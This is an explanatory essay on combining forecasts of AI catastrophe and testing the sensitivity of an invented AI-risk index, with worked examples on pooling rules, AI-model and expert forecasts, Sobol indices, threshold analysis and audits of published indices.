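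The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so the odds here are about 0.001 and 0.25. Their geometric mean is the square root of 0.001 × 0.25, or about 0.016, which converts back to a probability of 1.6%. The results of these two respectable rules differ by a factor of more than six.

The case for the arithmetic mean comes from the laws of probability. In 2,000 worlds like this one, half with a risk of 0.1% and half with a risk of 20%, we would expect 1 catastrophe in the first half and 200 in the second, for a total of 201, or about 10%. Using 1.6% would give only 31. The arithmetic mean is the right rule if the publisher thinks that one of the worldviews is correct and that the credences are the chances of each being correct.

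The arithmetic mean hardly registers differences between small probabilities, even when a forecaster has good reasons for them. If the sceptic's estimate falls from 0.1% to 0.001%, the arithmetic mean stays at 10% while the geometric mean of odds drops to 0.16%. The geometric mean of odds treats overconfidence in either direction alike, but if a single forecaster answers 0%, the result is 0% whatever everyone else thinks.

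A second argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after averaging. Suppose both forecasters learn something that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by four, so the sceptic goes to 0.4% and the concerned forecaster to 50%. The geometric mean of odds is now 6%, which a publisher would also get by updating the old 1.6% directly. The arithmetic mean of the new estimates is 25%, but updating the old 10% directly gives 31%.

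The arithmetic mean can pass this test if the publisher also updates the credence in each worldview. The evidence was more probable on the concerned forecaster's view, so it should raise the credence in that view. If both views made the evidence equally likely in a world without a catastrophe, that credence rises from 50% to about 61%, and the arithmetic mean with the new weights is 31%. Fixed credences are therefore hard to defend when the worldviews make different predictions.

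This technical choice became controversial in 2022, when *'Dissolving' AI Risk* put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% (the match with the example above is a coincidence). Alex Bates, who posts online as Froolow, had entered the essay in a contest for arguments about the future of AI. He called the figure radical for a contest with error bars of 7% to 35%. His calculation multiplied a series of conditional probabilities, such as the chance of one step towards catastrophe if the previous one has happened, and let each vary over the range of answers people had given him. His main point was that "means are misleading" when such inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, so he preferred to show the whole distribution, in which a risk below 3% was more likely than not.

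A simplified case shows how this happens. Assume that a catastrophe requires three independent steps, and that each step is equally likely to have a probability of 5% or 95%. That makes eight equally likely combinations:

| Steps with a probability of 95% | Combinations out of eight | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 3 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.24% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |

The arithmetic mean is 12.5%, yet in seven cases out of eight the risk is below 5%. The geometric mean of odds is 1.3%. A person who can't find out which case is real faces a 12.5% chance of catastrophe, although Bates was right that the mean describes none of these cases and that finding out would be very useful.

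Critics made much the same objection to his headline. The arithmetic mean of his results was 9.7%, which falls inside the contest's range, so whether his conclusion looked radical depended on how he summarised the distribution. One commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* defended the geometric mean of odds as a good default for combining forecasts from epistemic peers (people with similar knowledge and judgement), but allowed several exceptions and noted that the philosopher Toby Ord had argued against it.

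The two sides were partly answering different questions, one about how to combine forecasters' opinions and the other about one person's uncertainty over which world is real. The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to combine the opinions of forecasters who have each already weighed the possibilities. The arithmetic mean is better for an index that assigns credences to worldviews, because those credences are probabilities of being in one world or another.

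### Forecasts by AI models

The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), an online dashboard on which AI models forecast the risk of catastrophes, gives a pooled probability instead of an index score. The Forecasting Research Institute announced it in the launch post *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The Institute uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with at most one from each model family. At launch in September these were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to the Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model does its own web research every week, then submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources.

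The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four forecasts. The median was 6% for a catastrophe by 2050 that kills at least 10% of the world's population and has AI as its proximate cause. Opus 5 gave the lowest forecast, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra the highest, 7.5%.

The pooling rule matters less here because the forecasts are closer together. The headline median is 6%, which is the midpoint of the middle two forecasts, so those two must add up to about 12%. The arithmetic mean of all four is about 5.25%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 4.5%. The median ignores how extreme the outer forecasts are. If Opus 5's forecast had been 0.01%, the headline would still have been 6%. Agreement among these four forecasters is weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated experts, because OpenAI and Anthropic made all of them.

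In May and June 2026, the Institute put similar questions to human experts in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel also answered under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks.

| AI-caused catastrophe by | Four AI models | Experts | Experts, slow progress | Experts, rapid progress |
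|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 2% | 10% |

For 2050 and 2100, the AI models' median is higher than the experts' median, even when the experts assume rapid progress. The models' forecasts may assume rapid progress, or they may assign more risk than the experts do to any given amount of progress. The models' forecasts also came about three months later, when more recent news was available. The 6% alone doesn't distinguish these explanations, but the experts' conditional answers show how much their forecasts depend on the pace of progress.

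An unconditional forecast depends on an unstated credence in each scenario. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, one person who held all three of the experts' figures for 2050 (1% under slow progress, 5% under rapid progress and 2% unconditionally) would have to give rapid progress a credence of 25%, because 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. The same calculation gives 24% for 2030 and 38% for 2100. This reconstruction is rough, because progress could fall between the two scenarios and a panel's medians needn't fit together like one person's beliefs. Publishers can avoid the guesswork by asking each forecaster for the credence directly.

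The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises risk because policy and society have less time to adapt. This gives some support to the ratio of T to L in the invented index. The two groups disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before one killed 10% of the population, a possibility the formula doesn't represent.

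AIRO also has conditional forecasts, but they address a much narrower question. Each model forecasts the highest score on the Epoch index six months ahead, for which the median was 176 in March 2027. It then forecasts the risk again, assuming the score lands at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. Under that assumption, the forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by an ensemble factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

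This condition concerns how capable the best model will be next spring. Each of the four models estimates a one-in-four chance of a score at least as high as the one in its condition, so the score is a fairly mild surprise and is not the same for all four. Each model must still judge how fast takeoff will be after AI automates research, how hard AI is to align and how quickly governments will act. One model could reach 6% by assuming a fast takeoff and capable institutions, and another could reach the same figure by assuming a slow takeoff and ineffective ones. A reader who disagrees about takeoff can read the rationales but has no explicit value of T to replace.

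The factor of 1.42 shouldn't be read as the effect of capability on risk either. A high score next spring might also reflect heavier investment or fiercer competition, which could themselves raise the risk. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based on conversations with the Institute's staff, raises this general problem and a more basic one: AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. The staff expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still worse than top human forecasters at such questions.

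The Institute's staff told Astral Codex Ten that asking a model to forecast under a stated worldview, such as that of people who expect superhuman AI very soon, doesn't work. They said the model gives higher estimates for every question about AI without working out what the view implies. For now, a publisher who wants conditional readings for several worldviews should get them from people who hold those worldviews or from an explicit formula.

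Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees one advantage in AIRO's wider set of forecasts: it includes smaller losses of life and money, which people can observe and which might reveal something about the larger risks. Writing in October, he reported the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 as under 5%, compared with 6% at launch. The models' forecasts may have changed, or the Institute may have replaced one of the models. If the Institute had dropped Opus 5 from the original four models without replacing it, the median would have moved to somewhere between 6% and 7.5%, even with the other three forecasts unchanged.

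### With and without mitigation

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT-led survey of 272 experts, also had a conditional design, but its two conditions concern policy. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The experts judged 24 risks under each of two scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In the pragmatic-mitigations scenario, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address those risks.

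| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Catastrophic" here includes any event with over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, whereas the LEAP panel's threshold is 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people.

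Mitigations cut the number of risks above 10% from 18 to five, though none of the 24 fell below 5%. They also change the risks' relative order. Competitive dynamics (developers or states racing one another) is close to power centralisation without mitigations but well below it with them. Averaging the two scenarios would have hidden this change and required a probability for how governments will behave.

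Saeri and colleagues kept their scenario descriptions short to avoid anchoring the experts on particular numbers. They acknowledge that different experts may therefore have imagined different policies. One may have pictured mandatory licensing and another a few voluntary standards. A condition needs enough detail that everyone answers the same question, which is easier with a quantity such as T = 3 years than with a policy package.

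The survey also doesn't include an estimate of the chance that at least one of the catastrophes will happen. If each of the 18 risks were 10%, that chance would be 85% if they were independent, but 10% if they always happened together. The experts didn't estimate how closely the risks are linked, so anyone who combined their answers into a single reading would have to make an assumption about it.

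### Thirteen views of consciousness

An index publisher could copy the way the Digital Consciousness Model, from the research group Rethink Priorities, combines conditional and averaged results, although the model concerns a different subject. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) wanted to assess whether AI systems are conscious, that is, have subjective experiences, although experts disagree fundamentally about what consciousness requires. They chose 13 stances, ranging from neuroscientific theories to looser views, such as the view that anything resembling a living brain is likely to be conscious.

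The evidence comes from 206 indicators, such as whether a system is made of carbon-based molecules or how it performs on visual puzzles. Experts estimated how likely large language models (LLMs) of 2024 were to have each one. All 13 stances use the same evidence but weight it differently, so being made of carbon-based molecules counts heavily under some and hardly at all under others. The researchers set the same prior, a probability before any evidence, of one in six for every stance. They then calculated how far the indicators should raise or lower it under each stance.

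For the 2024 LLMs, the median result ranged from 2% under some stances to 57% under the one based on cognitive complexity. The combined result was 8% whether the researchers weighted all stances equally or by how plausible 13 consciousness experts found them. The two results matched partly because the experts' opinions varied enough to keep the average weights fairly even. For a reader convinced by the cognitive complexity stance, the relevant figure is still 57%.

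The average depends on which stances are listed as well as on their weights. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) offers an explanation of why the stances fall into groups, with cognitive ones favouring LLMs and biological ones counting against them. If stances come in families, weighting each stance equally gives the larger family more influence on the average, just as adding a second slow worldview lowered the average in the invented index. Shiller and colleagues warn that their average also treats the list as complete, although the correct theory may be one nobody has thought of yet.

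They don't endorse the 8% as the chance that LLMs are conscious, mainly because it depends so much on the one-in-six prior, which they chose partly because it made differences between systems easy to see. The combined evidence was about 0.43 times as likely if the LLMs were conscious as if they weren't, so a prior of one half would give roughly 30%. They are more willing to endorse comparisons. For nearly every stance and prior they tried, the evidence moved the probability in the same direction, and the ranking of systems was stable, with humans first, followed by chickens, the 2024 LLMs and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

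The level of the invented index likewise depends heavily on T, but a higher evidence score raises the reading under every worldview. In both cases, the publisher can defend a claim about the direction of change much more easily than one about the level.

The evidence layer still depends partly on theory. One indicator is whether a system consistently prefers certain activities, and an expert's answer may depend on what they think a preference is. If evidence included only what both sides of a dispute accept, some of the 206 indicators would have to move to the stances.

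### Letting readers choose

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranks 36 countries on national AI activity, using 42 indicators grouped into eight pillars (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024). Readers can change the weights of both pillars and indicators, because they may disagree about whether, say, research matters more than governance. This design is sensible because weights are largely value choices, and the publisher has no special authority over what readers value.

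MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive version of the Delphi results, gives readers a more limited choice. They can switch the mitigations on and see how much each risk changes, but they can't enter their own policies because the experts never assessed them.

For the invented index, a web page with two sliders for T and L would be enough. Readers could find their own reading and see how quickly it changes, without accepting anyone's credences. The drawbacks are that newspapers have no common figure to report and that people can adjust the sliders until they get the reading they wanted. Many readers will also leave the sliders where they found them, so the publisher still has to choose and explain default values, which makes the default a fixed reading.

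### A reading that nobody holds

One objection to averaged readings is that they may match nobody's view. Suppose half the experts expect a six-month takeoff and half expect ten years. The averaged reading in the invented index is 27.2, close to the reading of 25 for a three-year takeoff, which no expert expects. Those who expect six months would want emergency plans written before the takeoff starts, because there would be no time to write them during it. Those who expect ten years might prefer to spend the money on training regulators. A government that took 27.2 to mean a three-year takeoff could choose a programme that suits neither a six-month takeoff nor a ten-year one.

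The usual defence of averaging across worldviews is that a decision needs a single figure. An insurer that expects 2.3 claims a year needs that figure to set a premium, even though no year will have exactly 2.3 claims. Governments have also had to settle on single figures for the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage from one more tonne of emissions, despite disputes about the inputs. A government that refuses to weigh the worldviews still acts as if it had, since spending nothing on safeguards makes sense only if the risk is low enough.

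The reply is right about some decisions. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost only if the probability of catastrophe is above 5%. The concerned forecaster at 20% would buy it and the sceptic at 0.1% wouldn't, so the government needs some way to weigh their estimates. The safeguard is worth buying under the arithmetic mean, 10%, but not under the geometric mean of odds, which gives 1.6%. The government doesn't need to average the estimates when both forecasters would make the same choice. Both would buy the safeguard if it were worth its cost at any probability above 0.05%, and both would turn it down if the threshold were 30%.

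AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues against using probabilities of AI catastrophe in policy at all, because no validated method produces them and because a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Averaging the estimates doesn't answer this objection. If reasonable people can reject both 0.1% and 20%, they can also reject the average of about 10%, and reporting that average to several decimal places may make it seem more authoritative than the separate guesses.

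But the objection has less force against a conditional reading, which claims only that a result follows from its assumptions. It also doesn't excuse anyone from deciding, because declining to act on a possible catastrophe can impose risks on people who would reasonably object to them. It is better for the person accountable for the decision to choose the credences. A publisher can provide the conditional readings and the arithmetic, and can print an average as long as the credences appear next to it. A minister who gives a six-month takeoff a credence of 0.6 would then find it harder to avoid defending that number in public than if a publisher had already turned it into a reading of 34.4.

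## Measuring how far the reading moves

To show how a reading depends on contested parameters, a publisher first has to find out which of them matter. Uncertainty analysis measures how widely a reading spreads when its inputs vary. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to that spread. Many modellers call both sensitivity analysis, so a publisher who claims to have done a sensitivity analysis may have only a range, with no account of what produced it.

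The invented index is simple enough to try five methods on by hand. Its reading is E × L / (L + T), where E is the evidence score, T is the takeoff time and L is the time institutions need to respond. Suppose errors in the data could put E anywhere from 45 to 55, with 50 as the best estimate, and informed people put T anywhere from six months to ten years, with three years in the middle. L is three years unless stated otherwise.

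### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method starts with every input at its central value. The analyst moves one input to its lowest and highest plausible values, notes the reading at each, and returns that input to its central value before moving the next.

| Input moved | Lowest reading | Highest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence score, 45 to 55 | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| Takeoff time, 10 years to 6 months | 11.5 | 42.9 |

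Anyone can repeat this calculation, and the cause of each change is clear because nothing else moved. It is enough to show that takeoff time matters about six times as much as the errors in the data.

But the table has no case in which both inputs change. Weak evidence with a slow takeoff gives 10.4, and strong evidence with a fast one gives 47.1, so the true extremes lie outside the range the method found. The error is modest here but can be much larger. For example, an index might multiply AI's capability by its access to dangerous equipment, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and then multiply the result by 100. If both inputs are 0.1, the reading is 1. Raising either to 0.9 gives 9, but raising both gives 81, which testing one input at a time would miss.

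The statistician Andrea Saltelli has campaigned against this method for years. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42% did not properly explore the combinations of their inputs. Saltelli had earlier put the figure at 96%, in UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016). That estimate came from searching papers for the names of better methods, which misses papers that used a simple version without naming it. The 42% figure is more reliable because the researchers read the papers.

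*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* uses a geometric argument to show how little of the input space this method covers. Picture the possible values of three inputs as a cube, with the central values in the middle. Moving one input at a time reaches the centre of each face but never a corner, so every tested point lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube. The equivalent share is 16% with five inputs and about 0.25% with ten, leaving the rest of the space unexplored.

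But the 99.75% measures the test's coverage, not how much the reading changes in the places it misses. If a model is linear, changing one input has the same effect whatever the values of the others, so varying one input at a time is good enough. A weighted arithmetic mean is linear in its indicators, so the method can show how an error in one benchmark would affect the evidence score. It becomes unreliable once a publisher multiplies that score by a factor for takeoff speed. Ten more points on the evidence score add 8.6 points to the invented index if takeoff lasts six months, but 2.3 if it lasts ten years.

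### Recomputing under whole worldviews

Values for contested parameters tend to come in sets, and a publisher can change a whole set at once. To do this, the publisher lists the worldviews, asks people who hold each worldview for a value for every contested parameter, and computes the reading for each set of values while keeping the evidence fixed. The worldview band is the distance between the lowest and highest of these conditional readings.

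The bundles matter because the same ranges can produce very different bands. Suppose L ranges from one year to six and T from six months to ten years. In one pair of camps, those who expect a sudden takeoff think governments are slow, while those who expect a gradual one trust governments to react within a year. In another pair, those who expect a sudden takeoff think AI will speed up governments too, while their opponents expect both takeoff and government response to take a long time.

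| | Fast takeoff | Middle (T = 3, L = 3) | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff with slow institutions, slow takeoff with quick ones | 46.2 | 25.0 | 4.5 |
| Fast takeoff with quick institutions, slow takeoff with slow ones | 33.3 | 25.0 | 18.8 |

The band is almost 42 points wide in the top row and under 15 in the bottom row, although T and L cover the same values in both. An analyst who knows each parameter's range but not how people combine the parameters can't tell which band is right.

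The method covers only the views on the list. It also doesn't show which parameter is responsible for the gap between two worldviews. One way to find out is to move from one worldview to the other by changing one parameter at a time. In the top row, where the reading rises from 4.5 to 46.2, changing takeoff time adds 28.8 points if it is changed first and 27.4 if it is changed after institutions. Either way, takeoff time accounts for about two thirds of the gap. In a formula with stronger interactions, the order could matter a great deal, and the analyst should then report both results.

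### Monte Carlo sampling

A Monte Carlo analysis tests input values between the listed cases. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, draws a random value for each, computes the reading, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show the median reading, the range that holds 90% of the readings, and how often the reading passes any given level. Because all the inputs vary at once, the analysis includes combinations that testing one input at a time would miss.

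The difficulty is choosing the distributions. Suppose E stays at 50, L stays at 3, and the publisher knows only that takeoff will last between six months and ten years. The publisher could treat every year in that range as equally likely, or could treat every doubling as equally likely, so that a takeoff of six months to one year is as likely as one of five to ten years.

| Distribution of takeoff times | Middle reading | Share of readings above 30 |
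|---|---|---|
| Every year equally likely | 18.2 | 16% |
| Every doubling equally likely | 28.6 | 46% |

Both are ordinary ways of expressing ignorance, though the doubling version is arguably more natural for a quantity whose candidate values differ by a factor of 20. Running more draws wouldn't help to choose between them, because with 5,000 draws the sampling error on the 16% is only about half a percentage point, and the gap between the rows is 30 points.

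A publisher also has to decide what to sample. *Sensitivity analysis*, a chapter in the guide to COINr, a software package for building composite indices, lists five things to settle beforehand: the model, the assumptions to vary, their alternative values, the output to watch and the method. It advises against trying every alternative, since some don't fit the purpose of the index, and it warns that the spread is only a lower bound on the real uncertainty. An assumption the analyst holds fixed adds nothing to the spread, however doubtful it is. Bureau of AI's test has this limitation because it varied only the weights.

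### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based indices, also called Sobol indices after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure what share of the spread in the readings each input causes. The first-order index is calculated by taking the average reading at each value of an input, then dividing the variance of those averages by the variance of all the readings. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli used the same measure for the influence of indicators.

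To apply it by hand, let E be 45, 50 or 55 and T be 0.5, 3 or 10 years, with each value equally likely and the two inputs independent:

| | T = 0.5 | T = 3 | T = 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E = 45 | 38.6 | 22.5 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| E = 50 | 42.9 | 25.0 | 11.5 | 26.5 |
| E = 55 | 47.1 | 27.5 | 12.7 | 29.1 |
| Average | 42.9 | 25.0 | 11.5 | 26.5 |

The nine readings have a variance of 170.32 around their overall average, which is 26.465 before rounding. The column averages differ from it by 16.392, −1.465 and −14.927, so takeoff time contributes

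(16.392² + 1.465² + 14.927²) / 3 = 164.55

The row averages differ from it by −2.647, 0 and 2.647, so the evidence contributes

(2.647² + 0² + 2.647²) / 3 = 4.67

The remaining 1.10 is the interaction, because a point of evidence adds more to the reading when takeoff is fast. Takeoff time therefore accounts for about 97% of the variance (164.55 / 170.32), the evidence for about 3% and the interaction for 0.6%.

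If better data determined the evidence score exactly, the standard deviation of the reading would fall only from 13.1 to about 12.9. Settling the takeoff time would reduce it to about 2.4. A publisher who hires more people to clean up the data will therefore hardly reduce the index's spread.

A second measure, the total-order index, counts the variance an input causes by itself plus the variance from its interactions with other inputs. Here the totals are 97.3% for takeoff time and 3.4% for the evidence, so including interactions makes little difference. It matters more in the COINr guide's worked example, an index of 51 countries with 49 indicators. The guide varies the method for filling in missing values, the scaling of the indicators and the weights, then measures how far countries move in the ranking. Scaling causes 54% of the variance by itself and 80% with its interactions, so the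 first figure alone would understate its effect.

The example also shows that the result depends on which alternatives are tested. One of the three scaling methods replaced every value with its rank, which discards the distances between countries. According to the guide, this is probably why the choice of scaling method had the largest effect.

The same thing happens in the invented index when the ranges change:

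| Takeoff times | Evidence scores | Share from takeoff | Share from evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 3 and 10 years | 45, 50 and 55 | 97% | 3% |
| 2, 3 and 4 years | 45, 50 and 55 | 74% | 26% |
| 2, 3 and 4 years | 35, 50 and 65 | 24% | 75% |

Using the same formula, a publisher could honestly calculate any of these rows and report either that takeoff speed dominates the index or that it matters little. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, the preprint of the review, cite the economist Edward Leamer's worry that modellers will "massage" the ranges until the results look acceptable. They propose that auditors check whether an analyst has inflated or deflated the uncertainty of the inputs. For an AI risk index, that means publishing the ranges next to the shares and saying who supplied the ranges.

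Leaving out an input has an equally large effect. Takeoff time's share of 97% is correct only if L, institutions' response time, is known to be 3 years. If L also varies, with values of 1, 3 and 6 years equally likely and independent of the other inputs, that share drops to 74%. L then accounts for 22%, and the evidence and the interactions account for about 2% each.

Treating T and L as independent is also an assumption, and the two pairs of camps above show how much it can matter. If the evidence stays at 50 and all nine combinations of T and L are equally likely, the readings have a variance of 189. The variance rises to 289 if people who expect a fast takeoff also expect slow institutions and only those three matched pairs occur, and it falls to 36 with the opposite pairing. When inputs are correlated, the usual Sobol shares no longer add up neatly, because part of the variance belongs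 to both inputs and no calculation can assign it to one of them. One option is to treat the whole worldview as a single input, without dividing it further.

### Finding where a conclusion flips

Threshold analysis starts from the conclusion. Suppose a government intends to act if the reading passes 30. The analyst solves the formula for the takeoff time at which the reading is exactly 30:

50 × 3 / (3 + T) = 30

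which gives T = 2. The reading passes 30 only if takeoff takes less than two years. A minister doesn't need a probability distribution to use this result, only an opinion on whether takeoff will take more or less than two years. Two people who expect four years and 14 years can stop arguing, since they agree about the only thing that matters for this decision.

The same calculation can be done for the evidence score. With a three-year takeoff, it would have to reach 60 before the reading passed 30. With a ten-year takeoff, it would have to reach 130, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. Someone who assumes a ten-year takeoff and supports a trigger at 30 is therefore supporting a policy that no evidence could trigger.

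The threshold moves when the other inputs do. In general it is L × (E / 30 − 1):

| Evidence score | L = 1 year | L = 3 years | L = 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6 months | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| 50 | 8 months | 2 years | 4 years |
| 55 | 10 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |

So "less than two years" is the threshold for one combination of column and row. Someone who expects a three-year takeoff would be well below the trigger if institutions can respond in one year, but above it if they need six years and the evidence score is 50. With four or five disputed inputs, the thresholds no longer fit in a printed table, and the analyst has to choose which two or three inputs to show.

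A threshold also doesn't show how far a reading is from the cutoff, since readings of 30.1 and 47 both pass. If the government's 30 is a round number that someone picked, an exact threshold for takeoff time gives it too much authority. It would be wise to repeat the calculation with cutoffs of 25, which gives a takeoff time of three years, and 35, which gives about 1.3 years.

### Level and direction

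Whether the reading is rising can be much less sensitive to these assumptions than how high it is. In the invented index, a rise in the evidence score from 50 to 55 lifts the reading by 10% whatever the takeoff time, so readers who disagree by 30 points about the level would still agree that things got worse over the past year.

The COINr guide finds something similar in country indices, where scores can change drastically with the method while ranks are much more stable. An AI risk index can rank dates instead of countries, and a Monte Carlo analysis can count how often this year's reading exceeds last year's. The analyst has to use the same draw of takeoff time for both years, because nobody's view of takeoff changed between them. If each year gets its own draw from 0.5, 3 and 10 years, the reading rises in only six of the nine possible pairs, or 67%. With a shared draw, it rises in all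 three cases.

Direction isn't always safe, though. Suppose that in the same year governments set up emergency procedures that shorten their response time from 3 years to 2.5. Everybody accepts both facts, that the evidence score is up to 55 and that L is down to 2.5. The readings are then:

| Takeoff time | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 42.9 | 45.8 | +3.0 |
| 3 years | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0 |
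| 10 years | 11.5 | 11.0 | −0.5 |

For people who expect a takeoff of six months, a government that needs two and a half years to respond is still far too slow, so the new procedures hardly help and the stronger evidence raises their estimate of the danger. For people who expect ten years, the quicker response outweighs the evidence and the estimate falls. Threshold analysis puts the dividing line at a takeoff time of exactly three years, so a headline that the danger rose this year would be true only for people who expect a shorter takeoff than that.

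The worldviews agreed on the direction of change earlier only because one shared number changed and each worldview multiplied it by a fixed positive factor. They can disagree when a change affects the response side, as here, or when they give the indicators different weights. They can also disagree when people read an indicator in opposite ways, as participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk did with explosive economic growth. A publisher should therefore compute the change under each worldview and check that the signs match before announcing that an index has gone up.

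### Audits of published indices

In 2005, Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola proposed that builders of composite indices test their construction choices jointly. They tested the method on the United Nations' technology achievement index, which is also the OECD's worked example. The method treats each choice, such as how to scale the data or whose weights to use, as an uncertain input and rebuilds the index many times with a random option for each. Uncertainty analysis measures how much a country's rank varies across these versions, and Sobol indices measure how much particular choices contribute to that variation. Saisana and her colleagues argued that tests like these would make rankings more transparent and easier to defend.

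The European Commission's Joint Research Centre now uses this combination of Monte Carlo sampling and alternative models to audit indices when publishers ask. In *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025) examined a ranking of 139 economies on 78 indicators. They recalculated it 5,000 times, varying the weights of its seven main parts, the treatment of missing data, and how far the averaging let a high score offset a low one.

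The range that held 90% of the recalculated ranks was less than ten places wide for 85 of the 139 economies and more than 20 places wide for seven. Brunei, ranked 88th, had a range of 33 places, so its published rank is not very informative. In editions up to 2016, more than 40 economies had ranges wider than 20 places. The auditors attribute the improvement to a stricter rule on how much data an economy needs to be included.

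In *JRC Statistical Audit of Commitment to Reducing Inequality Index*, Saisana and d'Hombres ran 4,000 recalculations of Oxfam's 2017 ranking of 152 countries. Only about a third of the countries had robust ranks, meaning ranks that stayed within roughly five places either way. Georgia's published rank was 89th, and its 90% range ran from 74th to 144th. The auditors didn't regard all of this movement as a defect, because if the ranks had never moved, the three parts of the index would have been measuring the same thing and two of them would have been redundant.

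A 90% range holds 90% of the recalculations that the auditors chose to run. The audits call these ranges confidence intervals, but they are not confidence intervals in the statistical sense. A 90% range does not have a 90% chance of containing Georgia's true rank, and it would have been wider if the auditors had let the weights vary more. Saisana and d'Hombres also warn that the choices they tested might matter less than the background assumptions in the index's framework, which they did not vary.

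That warning applies to a 2026 pilot index that scores 27 countries on how well they could withstand democratic backsliding (a slide towards authoritarian rule) amplified by AI. Its five parts cover economic inequality, the information environment, divisions among elites, state capacity and political polarisation. Denmark scores highest, with 86.2, and China lowest, with 28.6. Changing the methods for filling in missing data, scaling the indicators and setting the weights almost never changed the ranking. Replacing the arithmetic mean with a geometric one did, and New Zealand fell from tenth place to 19th because its polarisation score is weak compared with its other scores.

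The makers chose the arithmetic mean mainly for simplicity, and say openly that it assumes strong areas can compensate for weak ones. That is a contestable claim about politics, and the only test that upset the ranking was the one that involved this assumption. If severe polarisation can bring down a democracy whose courts and ministries work well, New Zealand belongs nearer to 19th.

Another assumption lies outside all four tests. Of the index's 117 indicators, 88 measure the general health of a democracy and are not specific to AI. The makers included them so that, at the same level of AI capability, authoritarian states would lose more points than democracies. Their reasoning is that power is already concentrated in such states, so a less capable AI could do harm there. But this design helps explain why the top ten are all liberal democracies, and varying the weights by a few points would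 not show how much of that result it produced.

### Sampling over theories

A publisher could answer the auditors' warning by sampling background assumptions, such as takeoff speed, along with the weights and the treatment of missing data. The COINr software gives every listed alternative the same probability.

Sampling the weights does little harm, because no true set of weights exists and the sample only shows how much the result depends on a choice that somebody had to make. A takeoff, by contrast, will have a particular length if it happens, and people hold views about it. Drawing 0.5, 3 and 10 years with equal probability amounts to a credence of one third in each. In the nine-cell table above, three readings exceed 30, all in the column for a six-month takeoff. A publisher could therefore announce a 33% chance that the index is really above 30, and a reader would take this for a finding,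 when it is only the credence that the publisher gave to a six-month takeoff.

Perhaps nobody holds that credence. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration would have given almost no probability to a six-month takeoff in the next few decades, and some of the concerned participants would have given it much more than a third. Drawing T and L independently also assumes that learning how fast AI will improve would tell people nothing about how well governments will cope, which few people on either side believe.

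The 97% share for takeoff time has the same defect, since it comes from the same equal credences. With credences of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 in the three takeoff times, the share drops to about 85%. A publisher can still use Sobol indices to show that takeoff speed matters far more than errors in the data, because that ordering holds across a wide range of credences. But it shouldn't quote the percentage without stating the credences behind it.

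Sampling is easier to justify within a single worldview, because both sides accept the measurements and so can accept the distribution of their errors. With T fixed at 3 years, the errors in the evidence put the reading between 22.5 and 27.5. Repeating this for the other takeoff times gives 38.6 to 47.1 for six months and 10.4 to 12.7 for ten years. The three ranges don't overlap, so in this index no plausible error in the data could lead someone who assumes one of these takeoff times to the reading of someone who assumes another.

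## One number or a band

In the invented index, the readings under the three takeoff times range from 11.5 to 42.9. The publisher can print a single number or the whole range. Many readers will mistake the range for a margin of error, but a range can mean at least three different things.

### Three kinds of range

A measurement interval, such as 22.5 to 27.5 for a three-year takeoff, reflects errors in the evidence under one worldview. Better data would narrow the interval.

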